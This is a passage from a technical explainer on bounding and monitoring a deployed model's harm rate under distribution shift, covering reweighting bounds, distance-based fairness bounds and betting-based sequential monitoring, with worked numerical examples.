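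Ai and Ren also suggest estimating an upper limit on ρ from a small labelled sample from Q. Suppose the developer labels 200 deployment cases from group B and finds 12 harmful ones, exactly the old rate of 6%. The upper 95% confidence limit for group B is still about 9.6%, so the developer can't rule out a ρ of almost 0.01. With that ρ, the overall bound would be about 6.3%, and the model would fail even though nothing had changed. Ai and Ren's theorem also requires the estimate of ρ to be independent of the data the method uses to build the sets. They leave it to future work to find better ways of estimating the upper limit.

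Without deployment labels, the developer can calculate the bound for several values of ρ, as in the table. In the example, the decision changes at about ρ = 0.003. Someone who knows the users can then judge whether group B's harm rate might exceed 7.9%, which is easier than choosing a divergence. A developer who wants to release the model has an incentive to choose a small ρ, so it would be better for an outside reviewer to set the value, or at least for the developer to fix it before seeing the results.

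### Bounds over every shift within a distance

The developer can also bound the effect of a shift without naming a variable whose frequency changes. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) assume a limit on how far the deployment distribution can be from the training distribution, and bound how unfair a fixed model could become within that limit. One of their bounds is for *demographic parity*, which requires a classifier to select the same share of people from each group. The bound on the gap in selection rates in deployment is the gap under P plus a term for each group that depends on the variance of the group's weights.

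The same reasoning gives a bound on a harm rate. The change in the rate, s(Q) − s(P), equals E_P[(w − 1)H], which is the covariance between the weights and harm. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

s(Q) ≤ s(P) + √( Var_P(w) × s(P)(1 − s(P)) ).

In the running example, the second moment of the weights is 2.0, so their variance is 1.0. The standard deviation of harm under P is 12.2 percentage points. The bound is therefore 1.5% + 12.2% = 13.7%, before any margin for sampling error. Reweighting by group gives 3.0% for the same shift.

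The bound is this high because it must cover every shift whose weights have a variance of 1.0. In the worst of these, harmful cases become about nine times as common and harmless cases slightly less common, which gives a harm rate of exactly 13.7%. To certify the model at a 5% tolerance, even with no sampling error, the developer would have to assume a variance of no more than about 0.083. If only the group mix changes, the variance reaches that limit when group B grows from 10% to about 19% of cases.

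In return, this bound doesn't require the conditional distributions to stay the same. The weight w can depend on everything about a case, including whether the output was harmful, so the bound also covers a rise in group B's harm rate. But the user has to supply a limit on the variance of the weights, and estimating that limit from data would again require labels from Q. Chen and colleagues derive explicit formulas that are less general, because each assumes either covariate shift or label shift within the groups, and they note that the formulas can't simply be combined when both occur.

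Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with actual changes, using about 1.6 million US census records from 2014 to 2018. They trained classifiers to predict high incomes and measured the gap between men and women after moving each classifier to another state or a later year. A statistical test suggested that moving between states mainly changed the inputs, while moving between years mainly changed the labels. The covariate-shift bound on the demographic parity gap was useful between states for only some decision thresholds. The label-shift bound exceeded the actual change between years but was of the same order of magnitude. The statistical test used labels from the new state or year, so a developer couldn't run it before release to decide which bound applies.

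*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, a 2022 paper on fairness certificates, also caps the total shift at ρ, but splits the population by attribute and label before looking for the worst case.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* restricts the shift more tightly. Its guarantees for demographic parity hold for every possible mix of groups, but assume that nothing else about each group changes. If a classifier selects 80% of one group and 40% of the other, its overall selection rate must stay between 40% and 80% in any mix. In the running example, the harm rate would stay between 1% and 6%. This range is much narrower than the distance-based bound allows, and it doesn't require forecasting the mix or choosing a distance. But it depends on stable conditionals as much as ordinary reweighting does, so it would also fail if group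 B's harm rate rose to 12%.

### Monitoring after release

Labelled data from Q become available once people use the model, if someone checks the outcomes. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a betting test to detect when a model's risk exceeds a tolerance α. The test reverses the earlier betting bound, so the gambler bets that the harm rate is above α. Each case multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(X − α), where X is the loss on that case, between 0 and 1, and λ is a bet chosen beforehand, at least 0 and less than 1/α. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ.

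As long as the expected loss at every step, given what has happened so far, stays within the tolerance, the gambler can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most δ. The guarantee doesn't require weights, a support condition or stable conditionals, and the cases don't have to be independent. It covers one setting of the model at a time, so a developer who monitors 20 settings and switches between them would need a correction for multiple tests.

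The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones. If the risk stays above the tolerance by at least some fixed amount, the test will eventually raise an alarm, but this may take a long time. In the example where group B's harm rate doubles, the overall rate is 5.4% and the tolerance is 5%. Even with the best constant bet and δ = 0.05, the test would need about 18,000 labelled cases on average to raise an alarm. Nearly 1,000 of those would be harmful, about 70 more than expected at a rate of 5%. If the overall rate rose to 10%, about 150 labelled cases would be enough, about 15 of them harmful.

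The developer could detect the change in group B sooner by monitoring that group alone. The test set gives an upper confidence limit of about 7.4% for group B's harm rate. A betting test of whether the rate is still at most 7.4% would need about 230 labelled cases from group B on average to detect a rate of 12%. An alarm would show that the conditionals had changed, but not that the overall rate had exceeded 5%.

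A shift that comes late can take longer to detect, because the gambler loses money while the model is safe. With the best constant bet for detecting a 10% harm rate, each harmful case doubles the gambler's wealth and each harmless case reduces it by about 5%. If the harm rate is 3% for the first 1,000 cases and then jumps to 10%, the alarm comes about 1,700 cases after the jump, compared with about 150 cases if the rate is 10% from the start. Timans and colleagues prove an approximate worst-case limit on the delay that grows in the same way with the time before the shift.

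Their bets adapt to reduce this problem. The gambler stops betting while the average loss is below the tolerance, and can calculate that average from a window of recent cases. A shorter window lets the gambler react faster, but Timans and colleagues warn that it can make false alarms more likely.

Tests of the method used a 10% risk limit and δ = 0.1 on three tasks, with 50 trials of each. In the first, a classifier had to recognise images that didn't belong to its training classes, and these became more common in steps. The second used satellite images from later years than the training data, and the third used readings from a naval turbine that was gradually wearing out. Among the methods with a false-alarm guarantee, the betting test detected violations soonest. Tracking the average loss and raising an alarm when it passed 10% was sometimes faster, but it raised too many false alarms.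 The risks in these tests rose well above 10%, so the results give little indication of how quickly the method would detect a small rise in a rare harm.

The test requires the true outcome of each case it uses, and the setup assumes that this outcome arrives before the next decision. When outcomes take long to appear, as with students' grade averages, the alarm is delayed just as long. Timans and colleagues mention related methods that work without outcomes, including one based on how uncertain the model's predictions are. But without outcomes, no method can detect a rise in harm that leaves both the inputs and the model's outputs unchanged.

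Even with immediate labels, harm has to occur before the alarm is raised, because the gambler's wealth grows only when an outcome is harmful. If each harmful outcome doubles the wealth, at least five are needed to reach the threshold of 20. Most developers would also label only a random sample of cases. If they labelled one case in a hundred and the harm rate were 10%, the 150 labelled cases needed for an alarm would correspond to about 15,000 cases in total, around 1,500 of them harmful.
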